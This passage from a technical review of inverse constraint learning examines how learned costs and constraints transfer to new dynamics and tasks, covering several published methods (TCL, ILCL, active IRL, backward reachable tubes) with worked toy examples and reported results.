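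$$\varepsilon=\frac{2}{\eta}\,\max\Big\{(\lambda' d_1\sin\theta)^2,\;\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma}\Big\}.$$

- d₁ is the distance between the true cost and the learned one, ignoring differences that only move cost between earlier and later steps.
- θ is an angle that measures how different the two sets of dynamics are. If they are identical, it is zero and the first term disappears.
- ε₁ is the same kind of shortfall with the new reward but the old dynamics.
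- λ′ is the multiplier in the target environment.
- η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus, the discount factor and the minimum visiting frequency. σ also depends on the size of the problem.

(This version follows from the last steps of the proof. The printed bound halves the first term and leaves out λ′.)

The bound means that a learned cost transfers well if it already works for the new reward under the old dynamics, and if either the dynamics change little or the learned cost is accurate. But the bound is too loose to give a useful number. For a grid with 49 cells, 8 actions, a discount factor of 0.7, an entropy weight of 1 and penalised rewards between −1 and 1, the second term is more than 100 billion times ε₁, even with the most favourable values for everything else. The first term is more reasonable, as an error λ′d₁ of 0.1 and an angle of 6° would contribute about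 0.12.

The theorem's bound applies equally to constraints and to corrections learned without a multiplier, as long as the agent finds a new multiplier for the correction in the target, as Hugessen and colleagues propose. The proof treats r′ − λ′c as a single reward and does not depend on how an algorithm learned c. Yue and colleagues adapted the theorem from an earlier one by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour about transferring learned rewards.

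### Constraints that contain the old dynamics

A learned constraint may also describe something other than the true constraint. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that an idealised constraint learner marks both the states where failure has already happened and those from which it is unavoidable. Which states make failure unavoidable depends on the dynamics. At the same speed, a heavy truck 30 metres from a wall may be certain to hit it, while a car could still stop. A constraint learned from truck drivers would forbid that state to the car too. In simulations of a vehicle steering around a circular obstacle, the learned constraints roughly matched separately calculated regions where a collision was unavoidable, and the region was larger for a less agile vehicle. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a constraint learned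 from a vehicle that can stop or turn almost instantly would also suit less agile vehicles, whereas one learned from a less agile vehicle would make an agile one too cautious or leave it without a permitted route. They suggest learning constraints under several kinds of dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them forbid, but they have not tested this.

Demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave another ambiguity, which affects both rewards and constraints. Suppose the expert in the toy problem chooses a route by pulling one of three levers, and never pulls the left one, which leads to the shortcut through X. We cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the lever or X is forbidden. If the target environment swaps the routes of the left and middle levers, even a hard constraint against the left lever fails, because it now blocks the detour and the agent pulls the middle lever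 and goes through X. Lemma 5.2 guarantees that hard constraints carry over for some actions, but it does not help here because the expert pulled the middle lever in the source environment.

Watching the expert under both arrangements would show that X is what matters, because the expert would always pull whichever lever leads to the detour.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) uses this idea to learn rewards that transfer across dynamics. Its algorithm chooses the dynamics for each expert demonstration. It first cycles through the available options, then picks whichever should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Theorem 3.7 divides the remaining error into a part that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows and a permanent bias from parts of the reward that affect behaviour in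 the target dynamics but in none of the training dynamics.

They tested the algorithm on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, using 10 sets of training dynamics and 100 demonstrations. The table gives the largest loss of return over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the first column, the training dynamics are all about equally different from one another. In the second, some are much more alike than others.

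| Training dynamics for IRL | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| One set only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Each set in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Each in turn, then the most informative | 2.9 | 13.6 |

When the dynamics varied evenly, almost all of the improvement came from the variety itself. Choosing carefully mattered more when many options were similar. In a separate maze test, some of the most informative choices were mazes the expert could not solve. An expert with no reachable goal wanders at random, which reveals that the reachable cells are equally good.

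These results are for full IRL, with no known reward and no constraint. They show that a learned reward need not be tied to the dynamics of one source environment, so poor transfer across dynamics can come from the demonstrations. They are not evidence about safety, because the tests measured lost return, and a policy can violate a constraint while losing very little return. The problems were also small, and the expert's task was always the same.

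### Separating the constraint from the old task

When the task changes, a learned function may still contain part of the old task. For example, a tray-carrying robot could learn that leaning towards the old goal is good, when the only real rule is to keep the tray level.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to remove the old task without knowing the expert's reward. They assume only that the task's reward can be built from certain features, such as the distance to the goal. Their method, TCL, has three parts:

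1. It uses IRL to learn a total reward that explains the demonstrations.
2. It looks for a task reward, built from the chosen features, whose policy is as close as possible to the policy for the total reward. Whatever remains after subtracting the task reward is the residual. In practice, TCL learns the total and the split together.
3. For a new task, it treats the negative of the residual as a cost. It sets the limit to the highest cost in the demonstrations, and finds a new multiplier while training on the new reward.

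Suppose IRL has learned total rewards of 8.8, 9 and 5 for the shortcut, the detour and the third route in the toy problem, and the task reward must be proportional to 10, 9 and 5. The ideal split is a task reward of 10, 9 and 5 with a residual of −1.2, 0 and 0. But halving the task reward and using a residual of 3.8, 4.5 and 2.5 gives the same totals. This second residual is lower for both the shortcut and the third route than for the detour, so using it as a constraint would forbid both.

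Choosing the closest policy does not guarantee the ideal split. With these totals fixed and an entropy weight of 1, the rule would select about 0.6 times the true task reward, and the residual would again forbid the third route. Instead of assuming a known reward, TCL makes assumptions about the reward's features and how to divide the total, so its usefulness depends on how well it works in practice.

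The researchers tested TCL on three simulated tasks, each with 32 demonstrations. The robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15°, follow a wall at a set distance, or wipe a curved surface with enough force. TCL had the lowest violation rate in all the new test environments. In 6,000 versions of the tray task, with three different objects, it succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases. With two unfamiliar objects, it beat the next best method, ICRL, by up to 72%. The two baselines adapted from adversarial imitation and IRL did worst on the tray task because their constraints were too restrictive.

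In another test, the residual was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while the other methods' constraints were strongly correlated with it. A real robot arm also carried a T-shaped object after learning the constraint from a bar-shaped one.

TCL is close to the refitting approach, since it learns a function through IRL and then reuses it as a constraint with a new multiplier. Its success is evidence that a function learned without a constrained inner loop can transfer well. It does not show that leaving out the multiplier caused the improvement, because most of the baselines relied on a hand-defined task reward, and any mismatch with the expert's real reward would have ended up in their constraints. The test environments also mostly varied the object, the surface, or the start and goal, so the results are weaker evidence of transfer to entirely different tasks.

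### Transfer tests against IRL

TCL did much worse in tests by Cho and colleagues, whose method, ILCL, learns rules about the order of events. In the test environments, the navigation area was larger than in training and had different regions to visit or avoid, the surfaces to wipe had new shapes, and the peg holes were tilted by 45° or 90°, compared with at most 10° in training.

Four of the five baselines violated the true rule in more than 85.9% of episodes on every task. The fifth, one of the two hierarchical IRL methods, did so on every task except wiping, where its violation rate was fairly low but it often got stuck at the start and earned little reward. Three of the five baselines, including TCL, learn constraints, so these results are not evidence that constraints generally transfer better than rewards.

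ILCL had the lowest violation rates throughout, but still broke the rule in 63.3% of episodes on the peg task. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the Lagrangian method that trained the policy, which can allow violations that increase reward. They also checked one learned formula per task by examining only trajectories that satisfied it. These trajectories broke the true rule in 7.8% of cases on average, and in 11.2% on the peg task. The learned formulas were therefore mostly right, and much of the problem was that the agent did not obey them.

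Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, compared three IRL baselines on demonstrations from several tasks with shared constraints. In gridworlds, the baselines learned unsafe policies for new tasks and new dynamics. In a driving simulation, violations became more frequent when the learned penalty was combined with a new reward. This would happen if the new reward outweighed the fixed penalty. A single penalty may also fail to explain every expert, since tasks that share a soft constraint can need different multipliers.

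Demonstrations from several tasks help show which behaviour is really forbidden, because an expert with a different reward might take the third route. Kim and colleagues state that the demonstrations determine the cost up to scale if there are as many distinct expert policies as state-action pairs and the constraint restricts every expert. For a grid with 49 cells and 8 actions, that means 392 policies.

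Even this number would not be enough if all the tasks had the same dynamics. As long as the left lever always leads to X, an expert who avoids one also avoids the other, whatever the task.
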